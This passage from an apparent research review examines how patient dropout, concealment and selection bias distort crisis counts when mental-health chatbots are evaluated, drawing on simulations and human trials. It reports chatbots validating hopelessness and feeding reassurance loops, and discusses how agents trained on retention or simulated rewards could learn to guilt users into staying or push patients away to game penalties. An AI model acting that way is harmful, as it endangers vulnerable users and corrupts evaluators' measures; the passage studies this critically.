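Patients may have been angry rather than suicidal. A patient can confront the therapist and then get drunk because the therapist told him to, as in one journal. If most patients reacted like this, the low crisis count would accurately describe session 1, and the harm would have been the drinking afterwards.

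The three explanations can also combine, and then none has to be extreme. If the harmful agent cut each of the three chances (staying in the conversation, being in a suicidal crisis and voicing it) to 40% of its usual value, the count would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of what it would otherwise have been, which is enough to turn 16 crises into one.

The software logged every message, the patient's inner scores after each turn and the turn in which it detected each crisis. Steenstra and colleagues could use these logs to find out what happened.

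| Main cause | Length of the harmful agent's sessions | Patients' inner hopelessness | Spoken crises per message, at the same level of hopelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients left early | Much shorter than with other agents | Could be high or low | About as common as with other agents |
| Patients hid their distress | Similar | High | Rarer |
| Patients were angry, not suicidal | Similar | No higher than with other agents | About as common |

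The last column is the most informative. Suppose patients with a hopelessness score of 5 voice a crisis in one of every ten messages with ChatGPT Basic, but one of every hundred with the harmful agent. Shorter sessions could not explain that difference, because the comparison is per message.

Simulated patients in the booklet condition had nobody to hide anything from, yet their 16 self-harm crises fall within the range for the four ordinary agents (12 to 23). The simulated patients therefore seem to have hidden little from those agents, whereas real patients often hold back.

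### How often real patients conceal suicidal thoughts

About half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to a review of 22 studies by the psychologist Joseph Obegi. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) summarises the review. About half of the people who died by suicide had also denied such thoughts in the week or month before. In one of the studies, nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later.

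For *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (2025), Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues asked 6,770 people in 12 countries who had thought about suicide whether they had ever hidden this from a clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

If patients concealed half of their crises from every agent, every count would fall by half and the ranking of agents would not change. Concealment distorts a comparison only if patients hide more from one agent than from another. It therefore matters whether concealment depends on how the therapist behaves.

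*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence here. It surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had recently had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional, and 39% had not told that professional about the thoughts. Patients who felt a stronger alliance with their therapist were more likely to have disclosed, with 4% higher odds for each additional point on an alliance scale from 19 to 114. If the alliance caused the difference, a patient with a 61% chance of disclosing would have only about a 33% chance with a therapist they rated 30 points lower. But the survey measured both at the same time, and some patients may have come to trust their therapist because they had disclosed and the therapist responded well.

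Patients' reasons for withholding information also suggest that they would tell a hostile agent less. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two US surveys in which 38% and 37% of people who had been suicidal had withheld this from a clinician. The surveys also covered depression, abuse and sexual assault. Of the people who had withheld any of the four, 66% in one survey and 53% in the other gave not wanting to be judged or lectured as a reason.

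Clients also hide suicidal thoughts for reasons that have little to do with how kind the therapist is. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) analysed short essays by 66 therapy clients who had done so. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper on safety planning, describes patients who stay in treatment, complete the plan and seem cooperative while hiding their suicidal intent. An evaluation would record four full sessions of exposure and no crisis for such a patient.

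Patients who conceal are not always in the greatest danger. In the Australian survey, young people who had attempted suicide were more likely to have told their therapist, and suicidal thoughts were more severe on average among those who disclosed. Morrin et al. are right that some high-risk patients say very little, but this survey doesn't suggest that they are typical.

### What people tell chatbots

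Some people find it easier to confide in software than in a person. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* cites a study in which US service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard post-deployment assessment. An adolescent interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* said of an AI agent, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

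In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), 202 US adults with recent mental health problems explained why they had turned to AI for support instead of a person. The most common reason, given by 62.4%, was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if she went into hospital.

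But willingness to discuss distress with a chatbot may not extend to suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 58 people with significant depression or anxiety and found them less inclined to seek help with such thoughts from a chatbot than from friends, family or professionals. The two surveys are compatible, because Varadarajan and colleagues recruited only people who already used AI for support.

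People can also fear consequences when they talk to a chatbot. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six possible replies to a message from someone thinking about killing themselves. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or handed the user over to a human. Among participants with two or more markers of high risk, this preference almost disappeared. If such users expect an agent to bring in a human, they may keep quiet. An agent with a strict crisis procedure could therefore record fewer crises because its users have learned not to mention them.

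Whether a patient reports a crisis may also depend on whether the agent asks. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down offers of outside help and then changed the subject to medieval history. After that, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0.7%. The script was fixed, so the study can't show how real users would have answered. But a user who is still in danger has many more chances to say so if the agent keeps asking, and an evaluator who only counted crises would penalise the agent for asking.

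Unlike real patients, who tend to hold back, simulated patients tend to disclose too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing as one of the two most common problems with simulated patients, and criticises an earlier simulator for not making disclosure depend on the doctor's behaviour and the trust that develops. A simulated patient who tells every agent everything is equally likely to voice a crisis to each of them. This removes one distortion from the comparison, but it also hides a real difference in how likely patients are to disclose a crisis to each agent.

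Alex, the patient in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026), has three levels of openness. When guarded, she complains about stress at work. At the middle level, she mentions that her brother has died. She has to be fully open before she admits that she sometimes wishes she weren't alive. Alex has no plan to kill herself, so even this might not count as a crisis, but a therapist who never got past the first level would hear only about stress at work. *PatientAct* also makes disclosure depend on trust. In simulators like these, an evaluation of a hostile agent would probably record few crises even if every patient stayed to the end.

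### When the most vulnerable patients leave first

The calculations so far assume that all of an agent's patients are equally likely to have a crisis. If the more vulnerable patients leave sooner, those who remain are a lower-risk group, and the crisis count falls further.

Suppose agent C has 50 vulnerable patients, each with a 0.30 chance of a crisis per session, and 50 others, each with a 0.10 chance. After each session, 60% of the remaining vulnerable patients quit, as do 5% of the remaining others.

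| Session | Vulnerable patients attending | Other patients attending | Expected crises | Crises per patient attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 20.0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 10.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 6.9 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 42.9 | 5.2 | 0.11 |

The crisis rate falls by more than 40% from the first session to the last, although no patient has become safer. An evaluator who plotted only the last column might conclude that the treatment was working.

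If nobody had left, agent C's patients would have had 80 expected crises instead of about 43. Of the 37 missing crises, about 27 are missing because patients attended fewer sessions, and the other 10 because the patients who left were at higher risk than those who stayed. Dividing crises by sessions attended corrects for the fewer sessions but not for the difference in risk.

Patients at higher risk of a crisis may be more likely to drop out. In the German trial that Eicher and colleagues analysed, dropouts were more depressed at the start than completers under every definition of dropout, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Steenstra and colleagues built the same pattern into their simulation, where hopelessness drives both dropout and suicide. Suicide also removes patients from the count. Across the five conditions other than the harmful agent, 13 simulated patients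 died over the four weeks. Any who died before the last session could have no further recorded crises, so their deaths may have lowered an agent's later crisis count.

Early leaving can also raise the crisis rate. Some patients leave because they feel better, like the "justified quitters" whom van Dijk and colleagues excluded from their dropout rate. If an agent helps its less severely ill patients quickly and they stop coming, the remaining group is at higher risk, and the crisis rate per session rises even though the agent is working well. To tell whether dropout is raising or lowering the rate, an evaluator needs to know how patients were doing when they left.

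Selection can happen even within a single session. All of the harmful agent's patients started session 1, but if the most hopeless left first, those who remained were less likely to have a crisis. Evaluators could also check for this in the logs by comparing the last hopelessness score of each patient who left early with the scores, at the same turn, of those who stayed.

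## What leaving and staying say about harm

An evaluator can't see crises that happen after a patient drops out, but the dropout is also evidence about the agent, because people tend to leave treatment that is going badly. This evidence is imperfect, since some patients leave because they feel better or can't fit the sessions around their work, and others stay for months with a therapist who is making them worse. Research on human therapy gives a rough idea of how much a dropout rate reveals.

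### Weak alliances and dropout

The best-studied link between poor care and dropout is the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Patients with a stronger alliance do better on average, but alliance is only a modest predictor of who improves. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, with more than 30,000 patients, that found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. This means the two measures share about 8% of their variation (0.28 squared).

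The same review cites studies in which patients with a weak alliance were more likely to end therapy on their own initiative. *The one that got away* (2026), which examines how therapists experience sudden dropout, also cites a meta-analysis linking weak alliance to dropout.

Alliance ratings may be more useful once treatment is under way. In *Therapeutic Alliance*, a comparison of ratings by adolescent patients and their therapists, neither rating at the start of treatment predicted dropout. After three months, each additional point on the patient's rating was associated with 4% lower odds of dropping out. Patients whose alliance had weakened over those months were 4.5 times as likely to drop out as the others. But only ten patients dropped out, and the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 20, so the true difference could be negligible or very large.

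Researchers call a breakdown in the alliance a rupture. The patient may withdraw, for instance by giving very short answers or agreeing without meaning it, or may confront the therapist with a complaint. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.21). They did not pool data on dropout.

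Therapists can often repair a rupture, for example by inviting the patient to talk about what went wrong and accepting part of the blame. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* summarises two meta-analyses. One covered three studies with 148 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 between repair and better outcomes. The other covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29. "Outcome" in this research can mean symptom change, completing therapy or not dropping out, so neither figure shows how many dropouts a good repair would prevent.

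A 2025 trial protocol, *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach*, states that therapists who can repair ruptures prevent dropout. These correlations don't support so strong a claim, because patients who make up easily after a quarrel may also be more likely to stay in therapy. A more direct test is to train therapists to repair ruptures and see whether their patients do better. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* reports that a meta-analysis found no significant effect of such training on patient outcomes.

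Chatbots seem better at spotting ruptures than at repairing them. For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), Lee, Zhong and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations in which a user withdraws from a chatbot or confronts it. Three language models agreed with the intended labels more often than human experts did. But 22 experts rated the models' proposed replies only moderately effective, often because the model moved on to solving the problem too soon. The conversations were scripted, so no user could drop out, but an agent with this weakness could plausibly notice that a user is unhappy and still lose them.

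### Patients who leave before they recover

Patients who drop out usually have worse results than those who complete treatment. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* reports that 12% of patients who dropped out had recovered, compared with 60% of those who completed therapy.

Suppose these rates hold in a group of 100 patients, 20 of whom drop out.

| | Recovered | Not recovered | Total |
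|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 2.4 | 17.6 | 20 |
| Completed therapy | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 50.4 | 49.6 | 100 |

A patient who drops out has an 88% chance of not having recovered, so dropout is a fairly reliable sign that treatment has not worked. But of the about 50 patients who have not recovered, 32 completed treatment, so an evaluator who looked only at dropouts would miss nearly two thirds of the treatment failures.

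Dropouts may do worse partly because they get less treatment. In the same study, each additional session brought an average improvement of about half a point, while completers improved six points more than dropouts. A patient who left four sessions early would have missed about two points of improvement, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The most likely reason for the rest is that patients who were not improving were more inclined to leave.

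Therapists with above-average results also had more patients who completed treatment. They were considerably more effective than other therapists with those patients, but the difference was much smaller with dropouts. A high dropout rate is therefore some evidence that a therapist is less effective, and it is reasonable to expect the same of agents.

It is harder to find out whether therapists who lose many patients also make more of them worse, because deterioration rates, much like crisis counts, miss patients who leave early. In *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration* (2017), Saxon, Barkham and colleagues analysed dropout among 10,521 patients of 85 therapists, but deterioration among only 6,405 patients who had attended at least two sessions, completed therapy and filled in a questionnaire at the end. If every patient who felt worse quit immediately,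 their therapist would have a deterioration rate of zero.

Records from youth services in England allow a partial comparison. In *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree*, Edbrooke-Childs, Costa da Silva and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,995 courses of treatment, of which 72% ended by mutual agreement and 12% without it. Compared with young people whose symptoms had not changed, those who had improved had 0.58 times the odds of leaving without agreement. Those who had got worse had 1.25 times the odds, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.57) just includes no difference.

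If 15% of the unchanged patients had left without agreement, these ratios would mean that about 9% of the improved patients and 18% of those who got worse had done so. Leaving without agreement therefore helps distinguish patients who benefit from those who don't, but barely helps distinguish harm from lack of benefit.

The data may understate the effect of harm, because Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues could include only young people who had completed the same questionnaire at least twice. That would exclude a patient who quit after a very bad first session, as all the harmful agent's patients did in the simulation.

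### Leaving for reasons other than poor care

Some patients stop because they have got what they came for. Under the "good-enough level" model in psychotherapy research, patients stay until they have improved enough for their own purposes, which takes some patients three sessions and others thirty. A short treatment can therefore be a success. Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues cite a study of young people who had dropped out, in which nearly a third said they had been satisfied with their treatment or had improved. Therapists were not worried about the patients who left because they felt better. Some simulated patients with milder alcohol problems who left after one session may also have left because they had improved enough.

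Other patients leave for practical reasons. Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues list cost, distance, scheduling conflicts and long waiting lists. Most of these matter less for a chatbot, which is available at any hour and often free. But a chatbot is also easier to leave. A user may close the app because a friend has called, whereas a patient who has travelled across town will probably sit through a dull session. Ending a single chatbot session early is therefore weaker evidence against the chatbot than a walkout is against a therapist.

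Therapists' accounts of why their patients left are unreliable. Kullgard, Holmqvist and Andersson (2022), in *Premature Dropout From Psychotherapy*, asked 116 Swedish therapists to rate, from 1 to 5, possible reasons for a typical case in which a patient had stopped coming without notice. The highest-rated reasons were that the patient did not want to do what the method required (3.08), did not respond to it (2.99) and did not believe it would help (2.92). "The client was discontent with me" was rated lower, at 2.47. About two thirds of the therapists thought their bond with the patient had been good or very good.

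Patients may see it differently. Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues' predictors of dropout among adolescents include finding the therapist controlling or confrontational and feeling that the therapist doesn't care. The therapists in the Swedish survey were also relying on memory, and only 116 of the 594 people who opened the questionnaire completed it.

Still, 76% of the therapists had suspected that the patient would drop out, although only 23% remembered raising it with the patient. *The one that got away* suggests that a dropout that seems sudden can follow a long period in which the patient considers leaving but doesn't mention it. If so, what patients write to an agent may contain traces of that period.

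### Text counselling and the missing goodbye

The closest human parallel to a chatbot is counselling by text message. Open Up, a free service in Hong Kong, lets young people exchange messages with social workers and trained volunteers, often anonymously. Users can leave at any moment by not replying, as they could with a chatbot.

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, studied 6,207 first-time sessions from this service. They coded a departure as premature if the person ended the session abruptly, without announcing it or agreeing with the counsellor to stop. Someone who left this way ended the session early but did not necessarily drop out.

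Fu and colleagues tracked help-seekers' moods by having GPT-4 label each of their messages as positive, neutral or negative. They divided each session into five equal parts, averaged the labels within each part, and used a statistical model to group the sessions by how mood changed. Mood dipped and then recovered in 63% of sessions, improved steadily in 19%, and deteriorated in 18%.

People were far more likely to leave prematurely, without a goodbye, in sessions where their mood deteriorated than in sessions where it recovered (odds ratio 9.76). For example, if 20% of those who recovered had left this way, about 71% of those who deteriorated would have done so. People whose mood deteriorated were also somewhat more likely to have reported suicidal thoughts beforehand (odds ratio 1.28).

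This looks like strong evidence that an abrupt departure is a bad sign, though the method may explain part of the association. Most sessions got worse before they got better. If someone left at the lowest point, the transcript contained no recovery, and dividing the shortened transcript into five parts would make it look like a complete decline.

The labels could have a similar effect because Fu and colleagues counted expressions of gratitude as positive. People who end a session by agreement usually say thank you, while those who leave without a word don't, so the final messages of those who leave will tend to look more negative even if they felt no worse. Comparing moods at the same turn, before anybody had left, would avoid both problems.

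The study also omits the people who left earliest. Fu and colleagues excluded 67% of their initial 222,005 sessions for having fewer than four exchanges. This was sensible because some visitors open a chat without meaning to use the service. But if an evaluator of chatbots adopted the same rule, it would remove the sessions in which people left because the agent's first reply put them off.

### Predicting dropout from patients' messages

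If a patient's early messages showed that he was about to leave, an agent could respond and an evaluator could judge what had gone wrong. Smink, Sools and colleagues (2021) looked for such signs in "Alcohol de Baas", a Dutch programme in which people with drinking problems exchange emails with a counsellor for about ten weeks. Of 770 clients, 55.1% did not complete it. The researchers used several statistical models to predict who would finish, based on each client's first four emails and details such as age, education and smoking.

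Predicting that every client would drop out would have been right 55.1% of the time, while the best model was right 61.2% of the time. That model correctly identified about 80% of the completers but only about 46% of the dropouts, a figure calculated from the published results. A model given the personal details but none of the emails reached 58.7%, so the emails added little.

Clients who later dropped out more often addressed the counsellor with the formal Dutch word for "you" and mentioned their general practitioner, while completers more often mentioned the counsellor and the programme's online forum. The formality might reflect a distant relationship, but it might also reflect age or education. A model that used individual words did little better than guessing at predicting dropout.

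Most of these models counted words or categories of words. A current language model that read the whole correspondence, including the counsellor's side, might do better, but it would still have trouble with clients who quit because of something that happened after the fourth email. The last messages before a client leaves are likely to be more informative to an evaluator than the first.

### Patients who stay and get worse

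A low dropout rate is reassuring only if patients leave when they are being harmed, and many don't. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* cites research in which 35% to 40% of patients in therapy trials did not improve, and 5% to 10% of those ended treatment with worse symptoms than at the start. That would be roughly 2% to 4% of all patients. Their therapists were less likely than the patients to notice that treatment had failed.

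A good relationship can keep patients in a treatment that isn't working. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression*, a review, describes a 2014 study in which individual therapy patients with a strong early alliance were more likely to complete treatment, but did not end up less depressed or anxious than the others. In group therapy, early alliance did not predict completion.

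In the simulation by Steenstra and colleagues, Character.AI's "Psychologist" received the best alliance scores of any agent after the first session. On a 36-item questionnaire, it averaged about 56 points more than the harmful agent, or about one and a half points per item. But over four weeks, its simulated patients had the most crises of psychological decompensation and the most suicides.

| Agent | Alliance score after session 1, above the harmful agent | Dropouts after session 1 (of 30) | Decompensation crises, all sessions | Suicides, all weeks | All adverse outcomes |
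|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 55.8 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 268 |
| Gemini MI | 38.2 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 262 |
| ChatGPT Basic | 34.7 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 217 |
| ChatGPT MI | 31.0 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 362 |

The dropout figures, reconstructed earlier from the published coefficients, don't follow the alliance scores. ChatGPT MI had the lowest alliance score of the four but lost the fewest patients after the first session. It also had the most adverse outcomes, possibly in part because its patients stayed for more weeks and so had more time to have bad experiences.

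Most of the decompensation crises among Character.AI's patients happened to those who had come back after the first session. The coefficients for session 1 imply that only three of the 13 crises occurred in that session. The other ten occurred among the 17 or fewer patients who remained, perhaps among only a few of them, so a test that ended after one session would have missed those ten crises. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant.

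The transcripts suggest how an agent can be both likeable and dangerous. Steenstra and colleagues attribute many of these crises to co-rumination, or going over a problem repeatedly without looking for a way out. In one session, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The agent took up the image and kept giving advice about feeling along the walls, until the patient replied that there was no longer a "me" to do the feeling. In another session, a patient who died by suicide afterwards described themselves as a broken tool fit for the rubbish, and the agent called this a good analogy and elaborated on it.

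The agent never insulted anyone. It took the patients' descriptions seriously and stayed with them, which usually makes people feel understood. In its recorded thoughts, one simulated patient said the exchange "feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness". A clinician who looked at the results recognised the pattern from early in their career, when clients liked them but did poorly.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026) describes the same mechanism for other conditions. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues give the example of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot whether something is contaminated. The chatbot's reassurance eases the anxiety for a while, and the relief makes the person more likely to ask again. Someone who fears abandonment may ask whether the chatbot really cares. An affectionate answer feels good, so they ask more often and come to rely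 on it. In both cases, returning to the chatbot is part of the harm, so the harm would show up as high retention.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour became more common as conversations went on, and rose fastest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Newer models were safer than older ones, except in the Grok family. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, so the scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The conversations lasted ten turns at most, and the software ended them early only when it classified the test's aim as achieved. The study therefore shows that chatbots can start a loop in which their behaviour becomes more concerning, but not how long a real person would stay in it.

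### Why training an agent to prevent dropout is risky

Because dropout often accompanies poor results, a developer might want to train an agent to prevent it. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different replies, and those that earn higher rewards become more likely. If the reward depends on whether the patient returns the following week, training will favour any kind of reply that brings patients back, whatever their reasons for returning.

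Some of those replies would be good therapy, such as apologising after a misunderstanding. Others would be endless reassurance, agreement with a delusion, or hints that human therapists wouldn't understand. An agent could also learn to make goodbyes difficult, for instance by telling a user who wants to log off that the agent will be lonely. The reward is the same in each case. Companies that earn money from subscriptions or advertising have a financial reason to want users back, so they may train for retention without thinking of it as a clinical decision.

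Training an agent on retention would also penalise it when patients recover and leave. Suppose agent D helps 40 of 100 patients recover within two weeks, after which they stop coming, and 50 of the other 60 stay. Agent E helps none of its 100 patients recover but keeps 90 of them talking. On retention alone, E scores 90 and D scores only 50.

Steenstra and colleagues propose using simulated outcomes as the reward, so that an agent would gain from making patients less hopeless or preventing a suicide and lose from causing harm. This is much better than rewarding retention, but the agent's incentives would depend heavily on how developers weight the harms. If dropout carried the same weight as the other adverse outcomes, the agent would gain as much from preventing one dropout as from preventing one suicide attempt.

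A simple total could even teach the agent to drive patients away. Judging by the published totals, patients who continued after the first week had between four and five recorded adverse outcomes in each later week. An agent that lost a patient after session 1 would take a penalty of one for the dropout but could avoid a total penalty of more than ten over the next three weeks, because the simulation stops for that patient. Raising the dropout penalty would remove this incentive, but setting it too high would again reward the agent for keeping patients it was harming.

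The problem comes from ending the simulation when the patient leaves. If developers continued to simulate the patient's life for the full four weeks, they could base the reward on how the patient was doing at the end. The agent would then not be rewarded for losing a patient who was going to relapse, or penalised when a patient left because he had recovered. It could still learn to exploit whatever is unrealistic about the simulated patients. Steenstra and colleagues warn that developers could optimise agents to pass such tests while leaving them harmful in other situations.

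### Telling the cases apart

An evaluator could better interpret a departure by knowing the course of the patient's symptoms before leaving, the last exchanges with the agent, the reason the patient gives, and what the patient says or does afterwards. The table shows the expected findings in typical cases.

| What happened | Symptoms beforehand | Last exchanges | Patient's stated reason | Contact afterwards |
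|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovered | Improving | Thanks, plans for coping alone | Feels better | Still well |
| Agent drove the patient away | Unchanged or worse | Complaints or very short answers | Felt judged or misunderstood | Unwell, or getting help elsewhere |
| Something practical got in the way | No clear pattern | Ordinary conversation | Time, money or a technical problem | Often willing to resume |
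| Patient left in a crisis | Worse | Hopelessness, then silence | Often none | In danger, in hospital or unreachable |
| Patient stayed but became dependent | Unchanged or worse | Repeated requests for reassurance | Sees no reason to leave | Still using the agent |

Symptom scores are useful only if patients report them close to when they leave, so a questionnaire before each session, as in the simulation, is not enough. A few questions at the end of every session would provide those scores for patients who stay until then. For patients who leave halfway through, the transcript may be the only evidence available.

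A patient whose last message is "thanks, that's really helpful" may mean it, or may be using politeness to get away. Lee and colleagues count this kind of empty agreement as a rupture. Checking what the agent had just written and whether the patient's answers had been getting shorter can help distinguish the two.

An app can use a single question to ask patients why they left. The answer choices should include "I feel better" as well as complaints, and someone other than the agent should ask, because a patient who felt attacked by the agent is unlikely to tell it so. Many patients won't answer. Since those in the most danger may be among them, a survey in which most respondents left happily doesn't show that most patients did.

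Contacting patients several weeks later is the most expensive of the four, but only this can reveal a relapse or a suicide attempt after the last conversation. It can also correct a mistaken first impression, as when a patient who said he felt better was drinking again within days. In a simulation, evaluators could collect all four kinds of information at very little cost by giving each patient a questionnaire after every session, asking those who quit why, and continuing to simulate their lives until the planned end of treatment.

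## Attrition and harm reporting in chatbot trials with real people

Trials of mental-health chatbots typically lose about a fifth of the participants assigned to the chatbot. While an evaluator can keep simulating a patient who has quit, researchers running a trial with real people have to find those who left and ask what happened. In some trials, researchers reported that nobody was harmed without having asked the people who left.

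### How many participants leave

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials published up to June 2022. On average, 21.8% of the people assigned to an agent did not complete the questionnaire at the end of the intervention (loss to follow-up). The share who stopped using the agents was probably higher.

Thirteen of the trials lost 10% or fewer of their agent users, while six lost more than half. Among trials of up to eight weeks, small ones with high attrition seemed to be missing from the literature, perhaps because researchers are less inclined to publish them. The real average attrition may therefore be higher.

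The odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high for people assigned to an agent as for control participants (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.48). If a control group lost 18% of its participants, for example, the agent group would lose about 22%. Jabir and colleagues label the figure a log odds ratio, but they treat 1 as no difference, which is correct only for an ordinary odds ratio.

The choice of control group may explain much of the higher dropout among agent users, which would make it a weaker warning about the agents. In trials of up to eight weeks, agent users had 1.52 times the odds of leaving compared with people on a waitlist, and 0.96 times the odds compared with control groups given something to read or do. People on a waitlist may be more likely to stay because they can usually expect to get the agent at the end of the study and have no exercises to get bored with. Participants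 weren't randomised between the two kinds of trial, so other differences between the trials may also contribute.

Some features of the agents were also associated with lower attrition. In trials longer than eight weeks, agents with a symptom tracker lost 16% of their users, compared with 33% for agents without one. Programmes that added human support lost about a fifth, compared with a third for those that didn't. Jabir and colleagues made dozens of such comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in either the shorter or the longer trials that regularly asking people about their symptoms drives them away.

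The most important thing to know about people who drop out is whether they are more ill than those who stay, but only 12 of the 41 trials checked whether symptoms or similar measures at the start predicted attrition. More severe symptoms predicted it in two of the six shorter trials and none of the six longer ones. Many of the trials were too small to detect a moderate difference.

These figures describe an older generation of agents. The search ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 29 of the 41 agents followed scripts. Fourteen trials tested Deprexis or programmes based on it, which present lessons on depression as a simulated dialogue and aren't labelled as chatbots.

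### Fifty-one missing participants and no reported harm

A later trial shows how a chatbot can lose many participants and still appear safe. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) randomised 285 Cantonese-speaking adults to a chatbot or a waitlist. The chatbot offered a daily session for ten days, on topics such as anger, stress and loneliness. Participants could then revisit completed sessions for a week.

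A team led by psychologists wrote all of the chatbot's lines, and participants could reply only by choosing from preset options. Because participants could not type that they wanted to die, the conversation logs could not have shown a crisis even if someone was in one.

| | Chatbot | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 140 | 145 |
| Answered the questionnaire after 10 days | 118 | 132 |
| Answered the final questionnaire | 102 | 132 |
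| Missing at the end | 38 (27.1%) | 13 (9.0%) |

After ten days, the difference in dropout between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. By the final questionnaire, described in the paper as a one-month follow-up but scheduled for day 21, the chatbot group had lost another 16 people, while the number remaining in the waitlist group had not changed. Chatbot users then had almost four times the odds of being missing compared with the waitlist group.

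The 51 missing participants had started out more depressed and anxious than those who stayed. Their average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire was 9.57, just below the threshold of 10 for moderate depression, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire that goes up to 21, the averages were 11.22 and 7.33. These averages combine both trial groups, so they don't show whether the more depressed participants dropped out of the chatbot group in particular.

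Dropout made the chatbot look more effective in the trial by Tong and colleagues. Chatbot users had an average depression score of 7.80 at the start, and those who answered the final questionnaire averaged 6.85, an apparent improvement of almost a point. A statistical model that takes account of the earlier scores of people who later dropped out gave an estimated final average of 7.28, which reduces the improvement by about half.

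Tong and colleagues report no adverse events and conclude that their chatbots are "safe to use". They had encouraged participants to tell them about any discomfort or adverse event that the chatbot caused. The researchers could therefore count a harm only if a participant noticed it, blamed the chatbot for it, and reported it. A woman whose depression deepened after the session on loneliness might well have blamed her loneliness. Participants who dropped out could still have reported harm, but they had little reason to, and the researchers did not give them an exit survey.

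The absence of reports suggests only that not many participants suffered serious harm that they blamed on the chatbot. If many had, at least one would probably have told someone. Ten short scripted lessons were also unlikely to seriously hurt many people.

But even if everyone who stayed had reported perfectly, the risk could still be considerable. When none of n people has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n, or 2.9% for the 102 chatbot users who answered the final questionnaire. The trial provides almost no information about the other 38. If two of them had been admitted to hospital in the third week without telling the researchers, the admission rate in the chatbot group would have been 1.4%, and the published safety statement would be the same.

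The attrition in Tong and colleagues' trial doesn't show that the chatbot hurt anyone. Waitlist participants had a reason to stay, because they would get access to the chatbot when the study ended. Tong and colleagues also note that users have found other scripted chatbots repetitive and boring, and that the same may apply to theirs. Twelve people left their first conversation unfinished and never started another. They may have been bored, upset or busy. An exit survey could have helped to find out which, and Tong and colleagues write that they regret not doing one.

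### A control group that left faster

An earlier trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile's *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017), randomised 70 students to two weeks with Woebot, a largely scripted therapy chatbot, or to a control group that received an e-book about depression. Dropout was 9% in the Woebot group and 31% in the control group.

The paper's dropout figures are inconsistent. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 3 people, and these counts reproduce the published test result, but the paper gives a total of 12 losses, not 14. Its table of participants lists 24 people in the e-book group and all 34 in the Woebot group, which would mean the Woebot group lost nobody. In every version, the e-book group lost far more people.

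Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that students left the e-book group because an e-book gave them no reason to come back, whereas Woebot sent a message every day or two. Their leaving doesn't imply that the e-book was harming them, and the same caution applies to dropout in the trial of Tong's chatbot. Which group loses more people depends on what each group receives and expects to receive, so a difference in attrition can't be interpreted without knowing both.

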